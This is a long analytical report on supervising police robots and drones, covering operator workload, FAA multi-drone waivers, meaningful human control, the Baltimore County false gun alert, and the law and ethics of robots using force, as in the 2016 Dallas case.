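Nine officers tried the tool for 75 to 120 minutes each, on tasks such as finding a fight on a bridge and identifying a suspect from a description. All nine felt it greatly reduced their work compared with watching everything, and six said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance from the still image. One said he would rely more on flags the tool marked as high-confidence, which is safe only if those flags are right more often.

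Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a tool can let one operator effectively supervise multiple robots. Their evidence better supports using it to review video after an incident. The officers worked with recordings, so no robot was waiting for a response, and the reduction in workload was self-reported. A live trial could measure how many staged events an officer catches, and how quickly, while supervising two, five and ten robots.

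### One pilot, four drones

In the United States, Section 107.35 of the federal regulations forbids anyone to pilot more than one drone at a time. Police who want to fly several at once need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Las Vegas police received permission in September 2025 for one pilot to fly several drones at once. By late March 2026, 13 police and sheriff's departments and a power authority had permission for one pilot to fly up to four Skydio X10 drones, according to DroneXL (2026). Such permission was still rare. By comparison, the FAA cleared more than 1,000 public safety agencies to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight in the ten months to February 2026, as DroneXL reported from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained.

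How the FAA decides is less clear. Player and Stoltz write in Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that the agency has created a streamlined process for these waivers. But the FAA's John Meehan told a conference that the agency was still reviewing police requests case by case, typically with a limit of about four drones per pilot, and that no single template would fit every system (Zoldi, *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*). The two accounts may describe different legal routes. Meehan was discussing waivers under Part 107, the small-drone rules, while DroneXL places the Skydio approvals under Part 91, the general flight rules.

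An officer who is allowed to fly four drones at once may not be able to watch four emergencies. In Skydio's main police example, a drone runs low on battery, the pilot summons a replacement, and software flies both aircraft to and from the scene. In another, the pilot sends a second drone to a new call while the first flies itself home. The pilot is watching only one incident in each example. Skydio also advertises four simultaneous security patrols, which are closer to the patrol-robot queue.

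The FAA asks applicants to show that extra aircraft don't raise the risk of a collision or an injury on the ground, and that the pilot keeps track of what is happening. Skydio's software helps by showing every drone on one map and letting the pilot pause them all with one click, for example if a helicopter flies through. The company published its announcement without measurements of pilot workload or the conditions of the waivers. Even a perfect record on collisions would not show that a pilot can notice a gun on one screen while describing a car crash on another.

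A police drone pilot is already busy with one aircraft. In Dallas, pilots read incoming 911 calls, decide which ones need a drone, fly it and brief officers by radio, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. The programme has eight rooftop docks, but that is weak evidence of how many incidents one pilot can handle. A sensible local rule would allow several drones in the air but only one live incident per pilot.

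Private security companies want higher ratios. Sunflower Labs has a waiver for one pilot to fly six drones at once, and says this can support at least 18 installed systems because each drone flies up to eight hours a day (Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*). This is possible if the company schedules the flights so that no more than six drones are in the air at once. If the drones instead respond to alarms at random times and each flies a third of the day, more than six of the 18 will be needed at once about 39% of the time.

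A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would let drone operators employ flight coordinators without a traditional pilot's certificate to monitor flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. AirData, a company that sells drone software, says each coordinator could oversee several aircraft. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, shortly before its deadline (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

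### More staff, fewer alerts or fewer robots

A department whose operator can't keep up with fourteen robots has several options. The waits below use the same assumptions as before:

| Change | Average wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes | |
| Cut the fleet to ten robots | 2 minutes | Less ground covered |
| Filter out a quarter of alerts | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Some may be real |
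| Add an operator, with seven robots each | 52 seconds | Wages |
| Add an operator, with one shared queue | 17 seconds | Wages; each may leave an alert to the other |
| Answer help calls first | Just under a minute for help calls | Other alerts still wait about 14 minutes |

Adding a second operator shortens the wait most, especially if both can take any alert, because then neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. An experiment with 28 people and eight real robots gives some support to sharing work. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) concludes that strict specialisation may not be best, since overlapping responsibilities can give a team more flexibility. Software should still assign each alert to a named person.

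Staff are expensive, though, because keeping one extra post filled day and night takes more than four full-time people, even before allowing for holidays and illness. Fourteen robots would cost $294,000 a year at the $21,000 San Antonio was quoted for each K5. Filling the extra post would add roughly $180,000 a year at security guards' wages.

Filtering has fewer drawbacks. The Virginia officers wanted certain events recorded without an alert. One said that parking needs no response but that his agency wants the data. Sending such events to a log loses no information. Raising the alert threshold for weapons or fights is riskier because it hides real events along with false ones.

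Before any of this, the department should give help calls priority over other alerts. A button press needs no software to interpret it, and the caller hardly waits if the operator can drop a lost-property alert halfway through. The department can then decide how long other alerts may wait and limit the size of the fleet accordingly. It should test that limit at the busiest hour by having someone press a help button unannounced and timing the answer.

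## When is a human in real control of a police robot?

A person is in real control of a police robot if their reasons affect what it does and they understand it well enough to answer for the results. Someone can watch a robot's video, or even approve every alert, without meeting that standard. In October 2025, school safety staff in Maryland correctly rejected an AI system's warning that a student had a gun, but armed police still came and searched him.

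### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* began in the debate over autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep such control, but had no detailed account of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold, roughly, that people control an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child controls her driving in this sense, even on an empty road.

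Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two necessary conditions for machines. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not the humidity. Police who send a robot to search a flat want to find a suspect without hurting anyone else, so the robot should behave differently if a child walks into the hall.

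*Tracing* means that people can always trace what the system did back to at least one person who helped design or operate it. According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, that person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules would not qualify.

A robot can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. When Cogo Guebara pressed the emergency button on the K5 in Huntington Park, the robot told her to step aside and continued its round. It failed on tracking because the police wanted people in trouble to get help, but that reason had no effect on what the robot did. It did better on tracing, because the police chief knew that calls from the button didn't reach his officers and could explain why.

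Neither condition requires anyone to steer the robot, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough. An operator may control part of the process but not the part that matters morally. She may have too little information, misunderstand what the machine can do, or have no option except to press a button when a light comes on. Courts usually require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity for criminal responsibility, so a department that puts a person in the loop without these may be unable to hold her responsible fairly afterwards.

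### Six checks for a deployment

The two conditions are abstract, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that engineers can design for. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply fairly easily to police robots.

The first is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Makers of automated cars already specify an operational design domain, the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do, which may be less than it can do. A patrol robot may be able to follow someone out of a car park and down the street, but its owner has to decide whether it should.

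The second property is that people and machines represent the situation in compatible ways. For example, a robot's map might mark a room as "searched" once the camera has swept it from the doorway, while the commander takes "searched" to mean that someone looked under the bed. Even with a shared map, an officer could then walk into the room wrongly believing it is empty.

The third is that a person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system. Otherwise she is in a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for failures she couldn't prevent. The fourth is an explicit link between each of the machine's actions and a person who knows she is responsible for it. For a patrol, that could be a log of who approved the route.

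For a police robot, these properties suggest six checks, each applied to a named person:

| Check | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined area and task | Written limits cover where the robot may go and what it may do there | Request something outside the limits and see who or what refuses |
| Enough information | She can tell a wrong alert or action from a right one | Mix in staged wrong alerts and count how many she rejects |
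| Enough time | She can decide before the action takes effect | Time both, at the busiest hour |
| Competence | She knows how the robot fails | Freeze the video in a drill and see whether she notices |
| Authority to refuse | She can say no without asking permission | Look for refusals in the records |
| A working means to stop | Her "no" reaches the robot and everyone acting on its output | Cancel a response halfway through, unannounced |

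A good result on one check doesn't make up for a bad result on another. For example, better video doesn't help a supervisor if the stop command never reaches the robot. The fifth check is the easiest to overlook, because a department can grant people the authority to refuse on paper and still punish them for using it. If a year of records contains no refusals, either the robot was never wrong or people didn't feel able to say it was.

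### Three metres before the brakes

Some decisions come too fast for any operator. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, when someone steps in front of it. If link delay and the operator's reaction time add up to two seconds, the robot travels:

1.5 m/s × 2 s = 3 metres

before it starts to brake. If it then slows by one metre per second every second, braking takes another 1.1 metres (1.5² ÷ 2), for a total of about 4.1. An onboard sensor that triggers the brakes in 0.2 seconds would stop the same robot in about 1.4 metres.

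It's worse if the person is walking towards the robot at the same speed, because the operator would then need them to be more than nine metres away when they come into view, compared with about four metres for the onboard sensor. To stop within one metre when a stationary person comes into view, the operator would have to drive no faster than about 0.45 metres a second. The two-second figure is also optimistic if she supervises several robots, because it assumes that she is looking at this one.

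Collision avoidance therefore needs a *protective stop*, a halt that the robot's own safety system triggers without waiting for a person. This increases human control under the tracking condition, because the police want the robot not to hit anyone and the protective stop makes it respond to that reason sooner than an operator could. The tracing condition still requires somebody who knows what the sensor can miss, such as a toddler's foot.

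Human judgement belongs in slower decisions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, relate the tracking condition to Michon's model from traffic psychology, which divides driving decisions into three levels: strategic, such as where to go; tactical, such as whether to overtake; and operational, such as when to brake. For a police robot, the strategic decision might be whether to send it into a house at all, and the tactical one which room to search next. A person can make the strategic decision in minutes, and can also make the tactical one if the robot stays still while she thinks.

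In a standoff, anyone can halt a robot whose protective stop is triggered by people simply by standing in front of it. The team may want a mode in which the robot creeps forward instead. At 0.2 metres a second, a two-second delay lets the robot travel only 40 centimetres further, so an operator can supervise the movement herself. Before the robot goes in, the team should decide who may switch this mode on.

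### A standoff, a patrol and a drone

A teleoperated robot in a standoff does well on most of the checks. The area is one house, the task is a search, and the operator has usually trained with the machine. The operator often has time, because the robot can wait at a door while the commander thinks.

Authority is less clear, because the task can change in seconds. In Hyannis, John Ragosa's robot went from searching a basement to following an armed man upstairs. Before sending the robot in, a team should decide whether the operator alone can approve such a change, and whether the operator can refuse one the commander wants.

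If the link drops, the team can no longer stop the robot, but the robot is still responding to the team's reasons if it follows a fallback they chose beforehand. If it does something that surprises everyone, tracking has failed, and tracing may have failed too if nobody knew the robot could do that.

People exercise most of their control over an autonomous patrol before the shift starts. A manager draws the map, chooses which events produce an alert and decides what the robot tells people. It is therefore more important to check the manager's competence than that of the guard who takes the alerts. The guard has too little information to notice what the robot missed and, if the fleet is large, may not have time to deal with every alert. The guard should at least be able to suspend a patrol without phoning the manufacturer.

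When a drone takes off automatically after an alert from a camera or gunshot detector, nobody approves the flight. People control it through the launch rule they set in advance. Scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about whether this kind of control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Roorda's view that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures preserves meaningful control, and the opposing view, from Asaro and others, that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

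Whether a person needs to review an alert before anyone acts on it can depend on the response. A pilot can recall a drone two minutes after take-off with little harm beyond some unnecessary filming, so a rule set in advance is probably enough for the launch. Armed officers are much harder to recall once they have drawn their guns, so a person should look at the evidence before sending them. The drone's video can add to that evidence, but its launch doesn't, because the drone is only flying in response to the alert. A dispatcher who hears "the drone is already on its way" may still take the alert more seriously.

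Chula Vista's drones take an average of 97 seconds to reach calls where they arrive first, so a drone could be overhead before a two-minute review is finished. If the reviewer then cancels the alert, the cancellation must both recall the drone and reach everyone who has already acted on the alert.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system called Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly holding a gun, but he had a bag of crisps. No robot was involved, because Omnilert searches video from the school district's existing cameras, but a patrol robot or a drone launched by an alert would depend on the same chain of people.

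The official sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police school-safety facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
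| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the official timeline, officials cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* can be read as saying that they cancelled it after the police search.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated what happened in between, and The Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators said that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the message only after trying to reach safety staff and then speaking to police, who had already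 cleared the grounds.

Four students sued in November 2026, and their lawyers give a harsher account. *Omnilert*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, summarises the complaint, which alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, from WMAR-2 News, reports that one of the lawyers said the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on these claims. The district needs a better display if the principal overlooked the message, but a clearer rule about who decides if the override was deliberate.

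Sending the alert to more people gave more of them a chance to spot the crisps, but also to call the police. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint says that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's own monitoring team approved the image before forwarding it. The three officials then judged the alert correctly. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it properly before drawing their guns.

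The three officials did well on nearly all six checks. They had the image, reached the right answer within two minutes, and had the authority to cancel. But they had no working way to stop the response, because their cancellation closed the alert inside Omnilert and had no effect on a phone call outside it. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved. Automation bias may also have contributed, but the missed cancellation alone could explain the outcome.

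Competence is harder to judge. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching Omnilert on, but investigators couldn't verify this because they received no attendance logs.

Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*). That is defensible if the system is only the software, but meaningful human control requires including the people who receive the alerts, and by that definition the system failed. After the lawsuit, the company apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

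The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert. The student's grandfather did not accept this, and he also questioned whether the principal would have contacted police about white students. Investigating the software can't answer the second question, because the principal made that decision.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system and wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. The dispatcher check looks the most useful because it would work even if the principal never read the text, while retraining depends on someone remembering a procedure while looking at what she believes is a gun.

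The Lawyers' Committee also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception, since reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees a gun in person should call the police at once, but one who has only the picture from the cancelled alert has no new evidence.

### Is the concept too vague to test?

Critics say that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the context in which a system operates and gives designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report these objections and also ask who the relevant human is in a given situation, how a machine should recognise a moral reason, and whether every AI system needs to recognise one.

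The tracking condition is hard to apply mainly because of the word "relevant", which doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority. In a standoff, the commander may want a robot to go in now, a negotiator may want it to wait, and a neighbour may not want it filming through her window. The robot can't follow all three. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also divides human control into control over an AI system and accountability for what it does. A police chief who signs for a fleet of robots accepts accountability for them but may not be able to stop one.

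The vagueness matters because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a vendor can satisfy a vague requirement by putting a person in front of a screen.

One reply is to define real control for one kind of machine at a time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do this for cars that can switch between a human driver and automation, where the tasks are narrow enough to specify what the driver should control. The six checks do something similar for police robots. Whoever writes the robot's limits must still decide how to handle the neighbour's complaint, but the checks require those limits to be written down.

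Failures of human control can be clear even if the concept has fuzzy borders. We don't need a theory of relevant reasons to see that an emergency button should reach someone who can help, or that cancelling an alert should stop the police response to it.

The thermometer comparison suggests a way to measure tracking. Researchers can change one reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system's behaviour changes. In a drill, a department could send out 40 identical alerts, cancel 20 at random and count how often the response stops. If cancelled and uncancelled alerts produce the same response, the reviewer has no control.

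People still have to choose how much time or information is enough, which depends partly on what risks a city will accept. The four properties came from brainstorming among researchers from several fields, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not show that systems with these properties harm fewer people. A robot could also pass every check while doing something it shouldn't do at all.

Drills can also miss rare failures. If all 20 cancellations in a drill work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County gets 12 false alerts a day. If he is right, a procedure that fails once in 1,000 cancellations would send police after a false alert about four times a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successful cancellations in a row. Drills should therefore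 concentrate on the situations where a cancellation is most likely to fail, such as an alert after school hours that a principal opens on a phone.

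## Should a robot make police decisions or use force?

Software can help police decide whom to look at, but there is little reason to let it decide whom they stop, arrest or hurt. But when officers use force through a remote-controlled robot, a person still makes the decision and can be held responsible for it. American law probably permits this in rare emergencies, and police in Dallas killed a man this way in 2016. Nobody has good evidence on whether distance leads officers to use more force or less.

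### What discretion involves

Police discretion is an officer's freedom to choose whether and how to enforce the law. An officer who sees a rider without a helmet can fine him, warn him, or let him go because he is rushing a sick child to hospital. When the British Parliament debated the Scarman Report on the 1981 Brixton riots, it recognised that policing required "great discretion on the part of each individual police officer", according to Biometric Update's *Should police AI have discretion*.

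A Hangzhou traffic robot gives the father and a careless commuter the same warning. This does little harm because the father can ignore the warning and ride on. If the robot could detain him, its failure to make an exception would matter much more.

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that a robot can't be a police officer in the full sense. In his account, rights and duties define the role, and many of them are moral. An officer's right to arrest people comes partly from the community's need for security, and it is limited by the duty not to take innocent life. Officers therefore have to judge whether an end justifies the means, such as whether catching a shoplifter is worth a chase through a crowded market. Miller says existing robots can't make such judgements because they don't recognise moral considerations, let alone act on them.

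He also distinguishes authority from control. A sergeant has authority over a constable, who can recognise an order as legitimate or refuse it as unlawful, but she only has control over a robot, as a driver does over a car.

A protective stop keeps a robot from hitting a child, even though the robot doesn't understand why that would be wrong. But Miller argues that good rules can't always replace moral understanding, because the physical features a robot can detect don't reliably match the moral features that matter, and finding ones that do may be impossible. A raised voice, for instance, may mean a threat, but it may also mean that someone is deaf, frightened or watching football.

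This answer is convincing for open-ended encounters and less so for narrow tasks. A distance sensor, for example, is very good at detecting when a robot is about to run someone over. Miller's argument about moral agency is a reason not to blame a robot or give it an officer's powers, but it doesn't by itself show that a robot's decisions would be worse than a person's.

A robot can often avoid a hard judgement by asking a person. Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026) gives the example of a patrol robot that finds someone lying on the pavement at 3 a.m. who might be an assault victim, unconscious or drunk. The robot doesn't have to work out which, because all three are good reasons to call a human. This works only if the robot recognises that something is wrong and the person it calls answers.

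### Is the limit permanent?

Miller restricts his claim to existing robots and those likely to follow soon. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) go much further, arguing that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and that a machine without this ability can't have general intelligence. If they are right, no robot will ever fully take over police work, because so much of it depends on dialogue, such as calming a man with a knife or telling a threat from a joke.

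Landgrebe and Smith give two reasons. The first is that programmers have no explicit mathematical model of dialogue to start from. The second is that nobody can extend machine-learned models to dialogue, although these models have worked for tasks such as translation.

Progress since 2019 counts against the second reason. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which looks a lot like the extension that was supposed to be impossible. This doesn't strictly refute the claim, because no number of good conversations can prove that a machine could handle every conversation. But police officers don't meet that standard either. They misread people who are confused, deaf or speaking a second language, and cities still employ them. So the claim is doubtful as a statement about ordinary competence, and requiring perfection doesn't settle who should do police work.

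Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, reply that language models don't understand their prompts or their answers and only compute the most likely sequence of symbols. The earlier argument was about how a machine could behave, while this one is about whether it understands. If no behaviour would count as evidence of understanding, progress can't refute the objection, and a police department can't use it to predict what next year's robot will be unable to do.

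A robot's ability to converse well is also weak evidence that it can do police work on the street. In a stairwell, it has to interpret poor video, background noise and moving people, and it is dangerous if it misreads the scene but explains it fluently. Recent progress therefore makes it less plausible that robots will never have good judgement, but it doesn't show that any current robot has it.

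Better models don't make a robot accountable, though. A city can discipline an officer, and a court can question or imprison her, but neither can do this to a robot in any useful sense. A person will therefore have to answer for what the robot does, unless lawmakers devise an alternative.

### Suspicion by software

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion of a crime. The officer must be able to point to specific facts, not just a hunch. *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* (Simmons, 2020) discusses how this rule might apply to automated officers.

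The main argument for using software to judge who is suspicious is that it could be more consistent than officers and easier to review. Two officers may react differently to the same bulge in a jacket, as may one officer depending on who is wearing it. Software can apply the same threshold to everyone and record each time it flags someone.

Software's decisions could be much easier to review than an officer's. Suppose an officer makes 20 stops a year and finds a weapon in 10% of them on average. She has a 12% chance of finding none in any one year, so a year's results are weak evidence of her judgement. If the same software prompted 2,000 stops, its hit rate would be known to within about 1.3 percentage points. A court could then ask for that number instead of relying on an officer's account of her experience.

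Courts might have to consider whether a robot should make police decisions. Joh's *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* points out that American judges defer to police partly because they assume that officers have a special skill. That reason doesn't apply to an officer who stops people because of an alert on a screen. Judges could rely instead on the share of alerts that are correct, if it is high enough. An alert from the hypothetical station robot, which is right once in 527 alerts, would not give an officer reasonable suspicion.

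Software's consistency is less of an advantage than it sounds because it also applies to mistakes. If an officer wrongly thinks a limp is suspicious, her mistake affects people with limps on her beat, but the same mistake in a citywide system affects everyone in the city with a limp.

Biased patrols can also produce data that appear to justify them. In a preliminary draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Asaro (2016) expects automated patrols to go where earlier police records point, often to poor and minority neighbourhoods. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but robots spend twice as many hours in the first. They might record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. If next year's hours follow those records, the first district will again get two-thirds of the patrols, and the districts will never appear equal in the data. Occasionally sending robots to randomly chosen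 places would expose the error.

A complete record also may not explain a robot's decision. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, warns that even someone with an algorithm's source code may not know why it reached a decision. She cites Google engineers who conceded that they didn't fully understand how their search software worked. A defence lawyer could learn that the robot flagged her client at 9:14 p.m. with a score of 0.87 without learning which of his actions led to that score.

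Some reformers want robots mainly to reduce contact between police and the public. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that minimising face-to-face encounters is key to reducing misconduct, and that robots could make policing more objective. Fewer encounters would leave fewer chances for abuse, but police can often get this benefit without a robot, for example by recording a broken tail light on camera and sending a letter.

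An automated flag that someone is suspicious is probably best used as a lead that an officer has to check. The department should publish how often each kind of flag turns out to be right, and the officer should record what she saw for herself before stopping anyone. If she has nothing to add to the flag, a judge can decide whether that kind of flag has been right often enough to justify a stop.

### Dallas and the sniper comparison

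In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot 12 police officers in Dallas, five of whom died. During the standoff that followed, police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a Remotec F-5, a bomb-disposal robot, and detonated the explosive, killing him. Joh describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. Officers steered the robot, which couldn't make independent decisions, and decided when to detonate the explosive.

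A legal commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, finds nothing new in the case because a human controlled the robot throughout. It argues that liability is the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb himself, and compares detonating the bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, largely agrees on the law. It says the choice of weapon generally doesn't change the constitutional test, and that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations.

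The comparison works well for accountability. Investigators in Dallas could identify who gave the order and who carried it out, which might be impossible if software had chosen the target. The comparison also shows that the law already deals with officers who kill from a safe place, since a police sniper is often in no danger.

The comparison with a sniper works less well for the weapon. A sniper watches her target through a scope and can hold fire if he puts down his gun. A robot's operator may have a narrow or delayed view and miss a surrender. A bomb can also injure a hostage in the next room, and the F-5's makers hadn't designed the robot to carry a bomb to a person. Police who rely on the comparison should have to show that their operator can see a surrender and cancel the attack in time.

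### When the operator is safe

Three tests recur in the law on police use of force. Force is *necessary* if nothing less harmful would work, and *proportionate* if the harm it causes isn't excessive compared with the harm it prevents. A threat is *imminent* if it is about to be carried out.

American constitutional law is looser than these tests. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts consider whether the force was reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene. The United Nations' 1990 principles on police firearms are stricter and allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In his draft, Asaro argues that federal,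 state and local rules in the United States all fall short of international standards.

The tests apply differently to an officer in the room and an operator outside it:

| Test | Officer facing the suspect | Operator outside the building |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat | To her or to someone else | Only to someone else |
| Necessity | She may have no time to try anything else | She can often wait, back the robot away or try to talk |
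| Proportionality | Her own life counts | Damage to the robot counts for little |

A robot's operator can't claim that she feared for her life. If a man shoots at a robot, as the hostage-taker in Hyannis did, he is damaging property. His shots are still evidence that he would fire at the next person through the door, but police can usually avoid that danger by not sending anyone in. But they may have to act if he is holding a hostage or can fire into the street.

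Under *Graham*, courts allow for the split-second decisions officers often make in tense and uncertain situations. An operator who has watched a man on a screen for 20 minutes, with a commander beside her, has a much weaker claim to that allowance. Courts could apply the existing test more strictly in such cases without new law. Isaacs and colleagues think robots equipped to use force will require systematically rethinking the rules on force. A good start would be to state explicitly that danger to a robot never justifies deadly force.

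Whether the Dallas killing passes these tests depends on what would have happened if police had waited. Johnson had shown that he would kill, so anyone within his range was in danger. If he was contained and nobody was within range, the threat was less immediate. Welinder, a lawyer writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thought too few details were available to say whether deadly force had been necessary. Even if it was, a police department can't cite Dallas to justify using a robot against someone who merely refuses to come out.

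### Does distance restrain officers?

Welinder argues that robots could reduce the need for deadly force by making some threats less immediate. A robot that confronts an armed suspect in an officer's place could help with the arrest by using some form of nondeadly force. The political science blog Duck of Minerva similarly argues that an operator who isn't at the scene doesn't have to shoot before she is shot, which should calm the situation.

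The justification for killing gets weaker as robots improve. A robot that can deliver a bomb can usually also deliver tear gas or a stun grenade. *Duck of Minerva* calls it troubling that police might have this option and still choose to kill. But gas doesn't always work, and a gunman with hostages may start shooting when he smells it.

Opponents worry that police may use force more readily against a figure on a computer screen than against someone in front of them, according to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. Weapons could also misfire, and attackers could take control of them.

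Armed robots could reduce deaths while increasing how often police use force. Suppose a region has 100 standoffs a year. Without armed robots, police use force in ten of them and five people die. With robots that carry less-lethal weapons, police use force in 40 and 5% of those people die, which is two deaths. Three people a year survive who would have died, but 30 more are gassed or shocked. Police would have to use force in all 100 standoffs before deaths returned to five. Departments should publish both deaths and uses of force, because either figure alone would show only one of these effects.

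Researchers could measure the effect of distance fairly cheaply by putting officers through the same staged standoff, with half of them in the room and half operating a robot, and counting who uses force and who misses a real threat. If 30% of officers used force in one group and 50% in the other, the study would need about 93 officers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of dying, so it would probably understate how much a robot calms officers.

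### San Francisco, Oakland and Axon

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police kill with remote-controlled robots. The policy allowed this only when the risk to the lives of officers or the public was imminent and outweighed any other force option. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but wanted to be able to send one in with explosives. After a week of protests, the board reversed its decision. Police in neighbouring Oakland had discussed arming a robot with shotgun rounds that autumn, then dropped the idea.

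San Francisco's policy would have allowed roughly what Dallas police did, but with more conditions. Dallas had no such policy when its police acted. The Policing Project notes that without regulation, little prevents the use of armed robots, so a city that avoids the subject has not prohibited them. It also warns supporters that if an unregulated attempt goes wrong, the public could turn against harmless search-and-rescue robots.

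Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for a less-lethal robot in June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The remote-controlled drone would carry a Taser and could confront school shooters. Axon's ethics board had recently voted against even a limited trial with police. After the announcement, nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

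The case for a Taser-armed drone is strongest in a school shooting, where the threat is imminent, the possible victims are children, and officers may be minutes away. But the operator would have the difficult task of finding the shooter in a building full of running people, some of whom may be armed police in plain clothes. Officers would still have to go in, because a Taser can fail against thick clothing.

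In 2025, Florida set aside money to test school drones from the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel. The company's remote pilots can use pepper spray on a gunman or fly a drone into him. The people running such a trial should publish how often pilots identify the right person in drills, and how often they mistake someone for a gunman when nobody is armed.

Less-lethal drones also predate the Axon controversy. Asaro's draft describes a 2015 North Dakota law that allowed police drones to carry Tasers and tear gas, and five drones that police in Lucknow, India, acquired to pepper-spray crowds. Neither was limited to active shootings. Once a city owns such a drone for rare emergencies, police may want to use it at a protest or on a man who won't leave his car, so a narrow rule has to forbid those uses explicitly.

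The Chinese patrol robot AnBot shows why such rules need to treat moving and using force separately. Joh says it patrols independently, but a remote operator must command it to grab people with its arm or use its electrically charged riot-control tool. A ban on "autonomous robots" might cover the harmless patrol, and one on "autonomous weapons" might not cover the shocks because an operator orders them.

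### Force without an operator

*Observer* says police and companies around the world have independently adopted the principle that robots observe and humans decide. This is mostly true of force, but people chose that limit and could change it. Joh makes this point about the American military. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the military would not let a machine make lethal decisions. Joh says this restraint comes from policy, not technology, and thinks the military could abandon it if an enemy used weapons that make such decisions first.

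Some experts expect police to drop the limit too. Ivan Sun, a criminal justice professor at the University of Delaware, told a conference that robots using force was "coming up". He said robots could chase a robber for five miles without tiring and tell from 100 metres whether he had a weapon, according to Elliott's *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say*. Sun's forecast gives little reason for police to allow this. The value of spotting a weapon at 100 metres depends on how often the robot mistakes a phone for a gun.

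One argument for autonomous force is speed. Joh notes that some military decisions must be made in fractions of a second, too fast for human approval. This argument is weaker for police, who can usually wait behind cover or keep a robot at a distance. The clearest exception is a gunman who is already shooting.

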